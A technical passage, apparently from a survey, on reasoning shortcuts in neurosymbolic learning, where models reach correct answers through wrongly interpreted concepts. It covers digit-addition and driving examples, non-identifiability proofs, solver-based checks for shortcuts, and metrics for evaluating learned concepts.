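Takemura and Inoue credit their method's success to a one-to-one link between network outputs and logical statements, which makes the network output a definite digit. This can't be the full explanation, because NeurASP has the same kind of link and recognised no sixes, as they acknowledge, and for 77.7% of the upside-down sixes their own method still gave a reading other than 9. The methods also received the rule in different forms: DeepProbLog was given a plain either-or, whereas DeepStochLog was given a grammar that converts a reading of 9 in the rotated picture into the value 6. Some of the gap between the two may come from how the rule was written.

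The two successful methods also did less well on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, where DeepStochLog recognised 56.6% of the sixes and the matrix method 42.4%. When Takemura and Inoue withheld the 9 instead and reversed the rule, the USPS figures fell to 10.7% and 19.4%.

### Swapped and merged concepts

A driving model can swap pedestrians and red lights, as in the earlier example, or merge them by reporting a red light whenever either is present. In both cases it still makes correct decisions but explains them incorrectly.

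When such a model stops for a pedestrian and gives a red light as the reason, the explanation is accurate in one sense, because the inference layer did derive "stop" from the concept "red light". Someone with only a log of concepts and decisions would find a valid reason for every stop. They would have to look at the images to notice the error.

The decisions go wrong once the same concepts serve a different rule, as in the ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues used this example in their 2023 paper, and working through the cases gives:

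| In the road | Correct decision | Swapped concepts | Merged concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Reports a red light, goes | Reports a red light, goes |
| Red light only | Go | Reports a pedestrian, stops | Reports a red light, goes |
| Both | Stop | Reports both, stops | Reports a red light, goes |
| Neither | Go | Reports neither, goes | Reports neither, goes |

The ambulance drives at pedestrians and waits at red lights if the concepts are swapped, and never stops if they are merged. The new rule is correct, and the ambulance follows it given the concepts it receives, so checking the rule would not reveal the fault.

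Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, describe a car that confuses red lights with vehicles ahead. In a second task, deciding whether it may turn right, only a vehicle ahead matters, and the car stops for one that isn't there. Further training can also spread the confusion to new concepts. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues consider a model with the pedestrian shortcut that then has to learn a rule about stop signs. Because stop signs also make the car stop, the model may come to treat them as red lights too.

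Trained models take shortcuts like the ones in these thought experiments. In one of the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained models to add digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A model can then read even digits as odd ones and odd digits as even ones and still get the sums right, for example by reading 4 + 8 as 5 + 7. The team measured performance on the sums and the digits with F1, which penalises both false alarms and omissions and is 100 for a perfect model. Models trained with the semantic loss added almost without error but misread practically every digit, scoring 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. Logic Tensor Networks did much the same, scoring 98.1 and 0.3. DeepProbLog made more mistakes on the sums, scoring 85.1, and read the digits just as badly, scoring 0.1.

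The pattern is weaker but still visible in real driving scenes. On the full BDD-OIA task, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and only 39.4 on the concepts, even though its answers followed the rules by construction. A network that Marconato and colleagues trained directly on concept labels reached 60.3 on the concepts, so the task is hard, but the missing labels explain much of the gap. For some actions, DeepProbLog had merged all the true concept vectors into one. Not every wrong concept here is a shortcut in the strict sense, because the model also got many actions wrong.

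### Why more data does not settle the meaning

With ordinary classifiers, more examples usually help. Here they may not, and the proof is short. Write $f^*$ for the true extractor, $f$ for the one the model learns, and $\beta$ for the logical step from concepts to answers. Training maximises the average of $\log p(y \mid x; K)$, and the extractor affects this quantity only through $\beta(f(x))$, the distribution over answers. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues show that the average is as high as possible exactly when

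$$\beta(f(x)) = \beta(f^*(x))$$

for practically every input.

Two different concept vectors can lead to the same answer, as "pedestrian only" and "red light only" both lead to "stop". Consider an extractor that matches the true one except that it returns "red light only" wherever the true one returns "pedestrian only". It gives the same answer distribution on every input, so it has the same likelihood, but its concepts are wrong. Even an unlimited supply of correct, noiseless examples cannot distinguish the two extractors, because each example consists only of an input and an answer, and both extractors give the same answers.

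This result, known as non-identifiability, assumes that the network can represent the altered extractor. It shows only that the true extractor is not the sole optimum, so training might still happen to find the true one.

Training on every possible combination of concepts often doesn't stop a model from learning a shortcut, where it gets the right answers with concepts that mean the wrong thing. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested this on digit addition and on three-bit XOR, where the answer is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1. For each of three methods, they collected 30 models with almost perfect likelihood. On XOR, all of these models had learned a shortcut. On addition, the share was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the semantic loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks.

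The networks in this test could process both pictures together before predicting either digit, which makes merging easy. Such a network can output the pair (0, 9) for any two digits that add up to 9, such as 4 and 5. It has in effect learned to add, and uses the concepts only to encode the sum.

The usual assumption that concepts are independent discourages a model from being unsure about concepts that its training leaves open. Suppose an extractor gives a pedestrian scene a probability of 0.5 for a pedestrian and 0.5 for a red light. The probability of "stop" is then only 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Raising either concept's probability to 1 makes "stop" certain, so a "stop" label pushes the extractor to commit to one of them, possibly the wrong one. A model can therefore be highly confident in a concept and still have learned a shortcut.

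How much room a rule leaves for shortcuts is something one can put a number on. Yang and colleagues define the complexity of the knowledge as the number of concept vectors that an answer rules out, averaged over the data:

$$D_{KB} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)}\Big[\sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \not\models K\}\Big].$$

If there are $C$ possible vectors, the complexity is at most $C - 1$, reached when every label leaves exactly one vector. In the small driving task, "stop" rules out two of the eight vectors and "go" rules out six. If half the images are labeled "stop", the complexity is 4, well below the maximum of 7. Digit addition comes much closer to its maximum, at 93.3 out of 99 when all digit pairs are equally common.

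The measure depends on the data as well as the rule. A single example with the sum 0 rules out 99 of the 100 digit pairs, because only two zeros add up to 0. An example with the sum 1 leaves both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so by itself it isn't enough to tell which picture is the 0.

Yang and colleagues prove that if the complexity is below $C - 1$ and the extractor is unrestricted, some extractor has zero loss on the answers and an arbitrarily large loss on the concepts. This extractor again puts the probability on a wrong concept vector that gives the right answer. The concept loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true vector. It is 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and 13.8 at one in a million, and it keeps growing as the probability approaches zero. The loss is unbounded because it reflects how confidently wrong the model is, whereas the share of wrong concepts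 cannot exceed 100%. Yang and colleagues also derive finite bounds for extractors constrained by pre-training or a limit on confidence.

Marconato and colleagues (2023) identify four conditions that shortcuts depend on: the knowledge, the combinations of concepts that occur in the training data, the training objective, and the architecture of the extractor. The pedestrian shortcut comes from the knowledge, which is symmetric in the two hazards, so no new combination of hazards would remove it. The even-odd shortcut comes from the data, since training on all 100 pairs would expose it. In both cases, an objective that rewards only correct answers scores the shortcut as highly as the true concepts. The architecture determines which wrong mappings the network can represent. The (0, 9) shortcut, for example, requires a network that takes both pictures as input.

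The choice among the logical methods matters less, because all the designs from the previous section give the same conclusion for a definite concept vector that satisfies the rules. A shortcut that assigns definite values therefore works equally well in each of them. Researchers can count these shortcuts before training, using only the rule and the data.

### When answers are enough

A shortcut does no harm to someone who only needs answers on familiar data, because the model is as accurate and consistent there as it would be with the correct concepts. It matters little to a company that wants valid sums from scanned forms and will never look at the individual digits or reuse the classifier. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues say that shortcuts do not make these models unusable. Shortcuts do make the concepts less useful for explanation, for other tasks and for verification.

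Sometimes only the correct concepts satisfy every constraint. When Marconato, Vergari and colleagues repeated the XOR and addition experiments with models that had to predict each concept from its own item, the share of shortcuts fell to 0% for all three methods. In the digit task, such a model applies one classifier to each picture separately. Its reading of one picture can no longer depend on the other, so if it labels a picture 4, that label has to give the correct total in every sum that includes the picture.

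He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, describe how the classifier can then learn the correct meaning of each digit. If two digits sum to 0, both must be 0. Once the classifier recognizes zeros, it can learn to recognize ones from pairs that contain a 0 and sum to 1, and so on up to 9.

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, turn this into a general guarantee. They assume that a known rule produces the answer from $M$ items, that one classifier reads all of them, and that the items are independent draws from the same distribution. The rule must also give a different answer for each value that all $M$ items could share. Adding two digits meets this condition because doubling different digits gives different sums, and multiplying them meets it too. XOR on two bits fails because 0 and 0 give the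 same answer as 1 and 1. A classifier can misread every bit, swapping 0 and 1, and still get every XOR answer right.

Checking only repeated values is enough because independent draws sometimes produce the same mistake twice. Suppose that a share $q$ of all pictures are fours that the classifier labels as nines. Then in a share $q^2$ of the pairs, both pictures are such fours, and the model outputs 18 instead of 8. The share of wrong sums is therefore at least $q^2$. If 1% of the sums are wrong, this confusion can affect at most 10% of the pictures. As the error on sums goes to zero, so does the error on digits.

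For $M$ items, the same argument gives a bound on the concept error that shrinks only with the $M$-th root of the answer error. The bound is tighter for addition because misreading a single digit always makes the sum wrong. Once errors are rare, if 1% of sums are wrong, the classifier misreads at most about 0.5% of the digits. Multiplication lacks this advantage because misreading one digit doesn't change the product when another digit is zero. Wang and colleagues also bound the number of training examples needed to get the concept error below $\epsilon$. This bound grows roughly as $1/\epsilon$ for addition, but as $1/\epsilon^M$ under the basic condition alone.

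The condition also explains why the three-bit XOR models recovered once they read each bit separately. Flipping all three bits changes the answer, since three zeros give 0 and three ones give 1, whereas flipping both bits in the two-bit case doesn't.

He and Li reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They assume an extractor that already groups its inputs correctly, with all the fours and only the fours in one group, and just has to find the right name for each group. The task is then learnable if exactly one way of naming the groups satisfies all the constraints. If more than one does, more data cannot remove the error.

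Their example of a failure is addition modulo 9, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 9. Zero and nine leave the same remainder, so these two digits, and only these, can swap labels without changing any answer. Modulo 8 has two such pairs (0 with 8, and 1 with 9), modulo 7 has three, and modulo 6 has four. If a network can't tell the members of a pair apart, it should get about half of those pictures wrong, for a digit accuracy of about 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Takemura and Inoue ran these tasks with 25,600 training examples, and DeepProbLog reached 89.5%, 78.8%, 71.3% and 55.8%. Modulo 10 it reached only 3.1%, far lower than confusing a single pair would cause. The first four results are close to the predictions, which suggests that the network had learned about as much as it could from the answers.

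Both guarantees hold only under narrow conditions. He and Li object that Wang and colleagues' test requires inputs with repeated items to be valid, and in practice they often are not. Requiring independent draws is also restrictive. The models in the even-odd experiment used one classifier per digit and ordinary addition, yet got nearly every digit wrong because the 16 training pairs were not a random sample of all pairs.

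Driving does not fit the setting of Wang and colleagues. A pedestrian and a red light are different properties of one image, so there is no series of similar items for a single classifier to read. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues describe extending this guarantee to less restricted extractors as an open problem.

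## Testing in advance whether the constraints fix the meaning of the concepts

Before training, a program can check for shortcuts with definite concept values by listing every concept mapping that gives the correct answer on all the training cases. If only the intended mapping is on the list, the task has no shortcut of this kind. Any other mappings show which concepts a model could confuse.

### A task small enough to solve by hand

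MNIST-Half is a cut-down version of digit addition. It has only the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Suppose that one classifier reads each picture separately, and write $\phi(3)$ for the digit that it assigns to pictures of a 3. To get the training answers right, it has to satisfy

$$\phi(0)+\phi(0)=0,\quad \phi(0)+\phi(1)=1,\quad \phi(2)+\phi(3)=5,\quad \phi(2)+\phi(4)=6.$$

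There are $5^5$ = 3,125 ways to assign five values to five digits. The equation for 0 + 0 forces $\phi(0)$ to be 0, and $\phi(1)$ then has to be 1. The other two equations leave $\phi(2)$ open, but once it has a value, $\phi(3)$ is 5 minus that value and $\phi(4)$ is 6 minus it. Since no digit can be above 4, three mappings survive:

| Pictures of 2 | Pictures of 3 | Pictures of 4 |
|---|---|---|
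| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

The top row shows the intended mapping. The classifier reads both 2 and 4 as 3 in the middle row, and both 1 and 3 as 1 in the bottom row. Both shortcuts give two different digits the same value, so requiring each digit to have a different value leaves only the intended mapping.

The result also depends on which values the network can output. A classifier with all ten digits as outputs could also read 2 as 0, 1 or 5, which makes six mappings in total. Only the intended mapping, however, gives each of the five digits a different value.

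Finding these mappings is a constraint satisfaction problem. As in a sudoku, each unknown has a list of possible values, and the values chosen must together satisfy a set of conditions. Existing solvers can therefore find the mappings for larger tasks.

### Counting the mappings

The benchmark suite rsbench, which Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024, includes a program, countrss, that counts the surviving mappings. It represents a mapping as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each true concept value and a column for each predicted one. For pedestrians and red lights, the rows and columns are "red light", "no red light", "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". A 1 in the row "pedestrian" and the column "red light" means the model reports a red light when there is a pedestrian.

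Each cell of the table becomes a true-or-false variable in one long logical formula. Some clauses require each true value to map to exactly one predicted value. Others require $K$ to give the correct answer when applied to the table's predictions for each concept combination in the training data. Each solution of the formula is then a mapping that fits the data, and a standard solver can count the solutions. The table that swaps pedestrians and red lights is a solution, but a table that always gives "no pedestrian" and the correct value for red lights is not, because the car would drive on when there is a pedestrian and no red light.

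Users can add clauses that describe the network. One option is to require that each predicted concept depends on exactly one true concept, and no two on the same one. For three bits, this allows six ways of pairing true and predicted bits. Each predicted bit can then copy its true bit, flip it, or always be 0 or always be 1, so there are 6 × 4³ = 384 mappings in all. Bortolotti and colleagues' published counts for two simple rules match this setting:

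| Training data | AND of three bits | XOR of three bits |
|---|---|---|
| One example with answer 1 | 48 | 192 |
| One example with answer 0 | 336 | 192 |
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |

The counts include the intended mapping, so a task without shortcuts has a count of 1. For AND, an answer of 1 means all three bits must be 1, whereas an answer of 0 rules out only that combination. With all eight combinations, the six mappings left for AND correspond to the six possible orders of the bits. XOR also allows flipping any two of them. A network that reads each bit from its own picture cannot reorder them, which leaves one mapping for AND and four for XOR.

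The restriction on mappings can matter more than the rule. Suppose the training data for the small driving task with three concepts contains all eight kinds of scene. If the extractor can turn any scene into any concept vector, each of the six "stop" scenes can map to any of six vectors and each of the two "go" scenes to either of two, which gives $6^6 \times 2^2$ = 186,624 mappings. If each predicted concept depends on a different single true concept, only eight mappings are left, because the two hazards are either correct or swapped and the model can treat the green light in any of four ways.

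The restriction that lowers the count from 186,624 to eight also excludes the merged concept from the previous section, a "red light" that the model reports for either hazard. That concept depends on two true concepts, so the search leaves it out even if a real network could learn it. Marconato and colleagues point out that without the assumption that the network extracts concepts separately, countrss would need a formula with orders of magnitude more variables than current solvers can handle. Even with the assumption, they recommend approximate counting for tasks of practical interest. This gives an estimate that falls within a chosen margin of the true count with a chosen probability.

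### Searching for a second mapping

Often a designer only wants to know whether any shortcuts exist. Takemura and colleagues check this with answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which the user specifies the conditions a solution must meet and a solver lists every solution that meets them. For MNIST-Half, the program lets each digit take any value from 0 to 4 and includes a rule for each training sum, such as "reject any assignment in which the values for 2 and 3 do not add up to 5".

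The procedure first tests the intended mapping. If that mapping fails, the designer has made a mistake in the constraints or in the mapping. Otherwise, the solver excludes the intended mapping and looks for another. Takemura and colleagues prove that, among one-to-one mappings, the procedure reports a shortcut exactly when there is one.

They ran it on eight tasks from rsbench, listing at most 10,000 mappings for each. Four tasks use handwritten digits. CLE4EVR and Kandinsky involve the shapes and colours of simple objects, BDD-OIA is the full driving task, and SDD-OIA is a version of it with computer-generated scenes. The counts below exclude the intended mapping.

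| Task | Values to map | Shortcuts if values may repeat | Shortcuts if one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

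MNIST-EvenOdd is the task from the previous section in which models added almost perfectly while misreading nearly every digit. Its training sums are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 for the even digits, and 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9 for the odd ones. No sum mixes even and odd digits, so the reading of one group doesn't constrain the reading of the other. Each group has six readings that satisfy its sums, which gives 36 mappings in total, of which one is intended and 35 are shortcuts.

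The only shortcut left under the one-to-one condition swaps each digit with the one five away (0 with 5, 1 with 6, and so on up to 4 with 9). Every training sum combines a digit below 5 with one of 5 or above, so the swap raises one reading by five and lowers the other by five, and the sum stays the same.

The same mapping can explain a result from the previous section, where Takemura and Inoue trained DeepProbLog on addition modulo 10 and it read only 3.1% of the digits correctly. A network that shifts every digit by five misreads all of them but still gets every answer right, because the shift changes a sum by zero or ten, which makes no difference modulo 10.

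A faster test would try only swaps of two values, and a task would pass if every swap broke a rule. Ten digits allow 45 such swaps, compared with 3,628,800 one-to-one mappings. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without shortcuts always passes, but some tasks with shortcuts pass too. In their counterexample, three digits have to follow one another modulo 3, so only (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are valid. Swapping any two values breaks this rule, but replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 does not. MNIST-EvenOdd would also pass, because its shortcut requires five swaps at once. Exchanging only 0 and 5 turns 0 + 6 into 5 + 6, which changes the sum, and every other single swap fails in a similar way.

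### How hard the check is

In proving that this check is coNP-complete, Takemura and colleagues turn an arbitrary logical formula into a learning task whose shortcuts correspond exactly to the ways of making the formula true. A fast checker for every task would therefore also quickly determine whether any given formula can be true, and no one knows a fast way to do that. Counting the shortcuts is equivalent to counting the formula's solutions, which is #P-complete, like the weighted model counting that DeepProbLog uses.

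These are worst-case results, and the hard part is proving that no other mapping exists. When the rules are loose, the solver finds another mapping almost immediately.

Takemura and colleagues' timings don't show how long it would take to prove that a realistic driving task has no shortcuts. The researchers call verification practical because even the tasks with 21 values took about half a second, but those tasks have so many shortcuts that the solver reached its limit of 10,000 and stopped. It proved uniqueness only for tasks with four and five values.

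The size of the encoding also matters. According to Takemura and colleagues, rsbench's method goes through every possible true concept vector, which is feasible for the 3,125 vectors of MNIST-Half but not for the roughly 387 million of the full Kandinsky task. Their method avoids this by using only a few training cases, which has a drawback discussed below.

### Removing the other mappings

If the search finds shortcuts, the designer can add constraints until none are left. Takemura and colleagues do this by taking one shortcut, picking a value on which it differs from the intended mapping, fixing that value, and searching again. Each round removes at least one shortcut, so the procedure eventually finishes.

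Their example has the digits 0 to 3 and two sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Eight one-to-one mappings fit both sums. The pictures of 0 and 3 can have the values (0, 3), (3, 0), (1, 2) or (2, 1), and in each case the pictures of 1 and 2 can take the remaining two values in either order. Fixing $\phi(1) = 1$ forces $\phi(2) = 2$ and leaves two mappings, which differ only in whether 0 and 3 are swapped. Also fixing $\phi(0) = 0$ leaves only one mapping.

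A person can supply the same information by labelling groups of pictures. Once one group is labelled as zeros, only two of the eight mappings remain, and labelling the pictures of 1 removes the last shortcut. One label could never be enough here, because it has only four possible values and there are eight mappings to tell apart. In general, with $r$ possible values and $k$ shortcuts, a learner needs at least $\log_r(k+1)$ labels, rounded up, and at most one for each value on which the mappings disagree. A sensible strategy is to request a label for the value on which the remaining mappings disagree most.

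Repairing the handwritten-digit tasks takes few pinned values, even without the one-to-one condition. MNIST-XOR, MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math each need one, and MNIST-EvenOdd needs two, one for the even digits and one for the odd ones. For BDD-OIA, however, the procedure pinned all 21 values, and for Kandinsky all eight. In these two cases the repair specifies the whole intended mapping, so the rules contribute nothing to determining it.

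On SDD-OIA, the procedure failed even after 100 rounds, probably because of how the experiment encoded the task. Each round of the published procedure pins a new value, and pinning all 21 values leaves only the intended mapping, so it should finish within 21 rounds. Takemura and colleagues link the failure to their proof that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known. That can't be the explanation, because it is always easy to find a repair if it doesn't have to be the smallest.

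A pinned value is also easier to write into a solver than to teach to a network, which needs labelled examples of the concept. Marconato and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible extractor can fit the labels on the annotated combinations and still get others wrong. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination. Reading each input separately also helps with this problem.

Designers can also add a rule. For the driving task, Marconato and colleagues suggest the rule that a light cannot be red and green at once. A model that swaps the two hazards would then break the rule whenever there is a pedestrian and a green light. But listing the mappings shows that the rule isn't enough on its own. If each predicted concept depends on one true concept, and no two depend on the same one, the rule reduces the eight mappings to three, and one of these still swaps the hazards. That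 mapping satisfies the rule because it never predicts a green light. Labelling green lights would remove it too, without the need to label pedestrians or red lights.

Adding another task sometimes removes the ambiguity. He and Li combine addition modulo 3 with addition modulo 4. Each is ambiguous by itself, but only the intended mapping satisfies both. Combining modulo 2 with modulo 3 does not remove the ambiguity, because together they are equivalent to addition modulo 6, which is itself ambiguous.

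Such combinations are easy to get wrong by hand. Marconato and colleagues consider a training set with two examples, (4, 5) and (3, 2), and state that the sum and the product together leave only the intended mapping. A solver would have immediately shown that four mappings remain, since exchanging 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product.

### How far a result of "no shortcuts" can be trusted

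The one-to-one condition makes the results look better than they are. Takemura and colleagues argue that the condition does no harm when the intended mapping is the only valid one, because alternatives that reuse a value are then already excluded. This holds only if the search covered those alternatives. MNIST-Half has no one-to-one shortcuts, but an ordinary classifier can still label both 2 and 4 as 3. Trained models do merge concepts, as DeepProbLog did on the real driving scenes. The column that allows repeated values is therefore safer to rely on, though how often training ends in a shortcut also depends on the method, as Takemura and Inoue found on variants of MNIST.

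The counts for the four tasks without handwritten digits come from very little data. Takemura and colleagues wrote two to eight training cases for each by hand, and also reduced Kandinsky from 18 concepts to eight. Adding cases can only remove mappings, so a count of zero would also hold for the full training set, but a large count might shrink. For BDD-OIA, the solver stopped at 10,000 on eight invented cases, so the reported "at least 10,000" is neither an upper nor a lower bound for the 16,082 real training images. The count for those images is still unlikely to be zero, because Bortolotti and colleagues report that pedestrians and red lights both imply the correct action in all the training examples.

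Using the real data would be better, but the tools need a list of the concept combinations it contains, and no such list exists for unlabelled photographs. rsbench can supply one for generated scenes because the generator sets the concepts before drawing the picture.

The designer also has to supply the intended mapping. This is trivial for digits, but for driving it means listing everything in a scene that the network might respond to. The search can't find a confusion with something missing from the list. If pedestrians in the training images always appear on striped crossings, a network could learn to detect the stripes instead. A search with no concept for stripes would still report that the meaning of "pedestrian" is fixed.

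If the constraints allow only one solution, the designer knows what a perfectly trained model would learn. For methods such as DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, Marconato and colleagues show that if there are no shortcuts with definite concept values, any model that reaches the highest possible likelihood has the correct concepts. This holds even for models that can spread their probability over several concept vectors, because spreading it over vectors with different answers makes the correct answer less likely and so can't be optimal. The theorem assumes unlimited data and doesn't cover models that get stuck before they reach the optimum.

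He and Li estimate how much data is enough when the solution is unique, assuming an extractor that already groups its inputs correctly and fits all the training answers. To keep the concept error below $\epsilon$, the number of examples should exceed

$$\frac{1}{\kappa} \log \frac{|\mathcal{B}|}{\epsilon},$$

where $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of possible concept combinations and $\kappa$ is the probability of the rarest one. For adding two digits, with all 100 pairs equally common and a target of 1%, this comes to about 920 examples. If the rarest pair turned up only once in 10,000 examples, it would take about 92,000.

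## Measuring and improving the learned concepts after training

A search before training can show which concept mappings fit the rules and the data, but not which of them a particular model will learn. That requires comparing the trained model's concepts with the true ones on labelled test images. A few hundred such images can reveal a shortcut even when all the model's answers are correct.

### Comparing predicted concepts with true ones

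Concept accuracy, the share of concept predictions that are correct, misleads when a concept is rare. If 5% of road images contain a pedestrian, a model that never reports one is still right about pedestrians 95% of the time. The F1 score leaves out the easy cases, in which the concept is absent and the model does not report it:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of images in which the model correctly reports a pedestrian, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. A model that never reports a pedestrian scores 0. With many concepts, researchers usually average the scores, which can hide a serious fault. A driving model that scores 1 on 20 concepts and 0 on pedestrians would still average 0.95.

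A confusion matrix gives more detail, with a row for each true value and a column for each predicted one. If a model reads fours as nines, those examples are counted in row 4, column 9. Swapped concepts show up as high counts away from the diagonal, and merged concepts leave some columns empty.

The empty columns are the basis of a measure called concept collapse, which Bortolotti and colleagues include in rsbench:

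$$\mathrm{Cls} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}.$$

In this formula, $m$ is the number of different concept vectors that occur in the test, either true or predicted, and $p$ is the number that the model predicts at least once. Pedestrians and red lights can form four vectors. A model that reports only a red light whenever either hazard is present uses two of them, so its collapse is 0.5. A model that swaps the hazards uses all four and has a collapse of 0, the same as a perfect model. The measure is also fragile, because a vector counts as used after a single stray prediction.

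Measuring collapse still helps us decide whether a model can be repaired. If a digit classifier has only shuffled its labels, a person can look at a few pictures per label and rename them. Marconato and colleagues point out that renaming fails when the model has merged concepts, because if sixes and eights get the same label, a new name for that label can't separate them.

Calibration error measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A program sorts the concept predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

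$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions. If a model has swapped the two hazards and is 99% confident, its error on images with exactly one hazard is 0.99. If it gives each hazard a probability of 0.5 and is right half the time, the error is 0. Low calibration error therefore doesn't mean that the concepts are correct, only that the confidence is a fair guide to how often they are.

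All these measures need test images with concept labels. Accuracy, F1 and calibration error for one concept need labels only for that concept. A confusion matrix of whole concept vectors needs a label for every concept in each image, and enough images of each combination of concept values. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are over two million possible combinations, so most rows of the matrix will be empty.

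Without any labels, a developer can train several models and compare their concepts. If only one mapping fits the task, perfectly trained models must all agree, so disagreement suggests that more than one fits. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained 20 models to tell whether two pictures of zeros and ones show different digits. All 20 learned to answer correctly, but 11 had swapped 0 and 1. At these odds, two models picked at random would disagree about half the time, and five would all agree only about 7% of the time. Agreement is weaker evidence that only one mapping fits, because on some tasks every run learns the same shortcut.

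### High answer scores with low concept scores

Bortolotti and colleagues measured answers and concepts side by side for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, neither of which had concept labels in training. The tasks were addition with only even or only odd pairs, a puzzle about patterns of coloured shapes (Kandinsky), and computer-generated driving scenes. The scores are averages over ten runs:

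| Task | Model | F1, answers | F1, concepts | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odd addition | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Even-odd addition | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Kandinsky | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Kandinsky | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Simulated driving | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Simulated driving | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

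Concept scores are far below answer scores in every row. On the Kandinsky puzzle, Logic Tensor Networks used nearly all the available concept vectors but still got most concepts wrong, a failure that the collapse measure does not detect.

Another test on the simulated scenes followed the ambulance example, keeping the trained extractors and changing only the rules. A model with correct concepts should score almost as well under the new rules, but DeepProbLog's score on the actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and Logic Tensor Networks' fell from 0.82 to 0.72.

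### One added sum, and very different results

If the rules allow several mappings, the obvious remedy is to add rules or examples until only one is left. In July 2026, Takemura and Inoue tested how well this works on MNIST-Half, which uses the digits 0 to 4 and four training sums. They first added the sum 0 + 2 = 2. Since 0 + 0 = 0 already fixes the reading of zeros, the new sum fixes the reading of twos. The original sums 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 then fix threes and fours, so only the intended mapping is left. The sums 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 are logically redundant, although they train the network more directly.

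The table shows the percentage of test digits that each model read correctly, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Original four sums | Plus 0 + 2 | Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | Plus 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | Plus all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, digit pairs listed | 41.1 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, sum computed | 41.0 | 41.1 | 91.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 99.5 |
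| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepStochLog | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The make-up of the test set explains several of these figures. MNIST has 5,139 test pictures of the digits 0 to 4, and 41.2% of them are zeros (980) or ones (1,135). Every mapping that fits the original sums labels the zeros and ones correctly, and every shortcut mislabels all the twos, threes and fours. A shortcut therefore scores about 41%, so NeurASP and the matrix method, which scored 41.1%, must have learned one in practically every run.

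With the fifth sum, NeurASP's accuracy rose to 97.4%, but only when its program listed the digit pairs that make each sum. When the program computed the sum instead, accuracy stayed at 41.1%. The list doesn't seem to have revealed the digits, because it made no difference on the original task. The two programs apparently encoded the same knowledge, but training reached the single correct solution only with the list.

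The score of 19.1% for Logic Tensor Networks has a different cause. It matches the share of zeros in the test set, and also the share of fours, so the network probably read every picture as the same digit. It must also have got some of the training sums wrong, because any mapping that gets them all right scores at least 41.2% here. This points to failed training. Takemura and Inoue describe such models as stuck in shortcuts, but a shortcut would give correct sums.

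DeepProbLog's 0.2% is far below chance, since guessing among ten digits would give about 10%. Ambiguity, to which Takemura and Inoue attribute the low scores on the original task, can't explain why a model misreads even zeros and ones, or why one still scores 0.2% when only one mapping is left. In the same paper's experiment on addition modulo 9, DeepProbLog read 89.5% of digits correctly. In a two-digit task without shortcuts, van Krieken and colleagues got 99.9% with the semantic loss, which for such tasks is the same training loss as DeepProbLog's. DeepProbLog also has near-zero concept scores on even-odd addition, but those aren't comparable, because there a valid shortcut misreads every digit. A fault in the set-up or the scoring, such as outputs matched to the wrong digits, seems a more likely cause of the 0.2% than a weakness of the method, and likewise for DeepStochLog's scores of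 1% or less.

### Labelling some of the concepts

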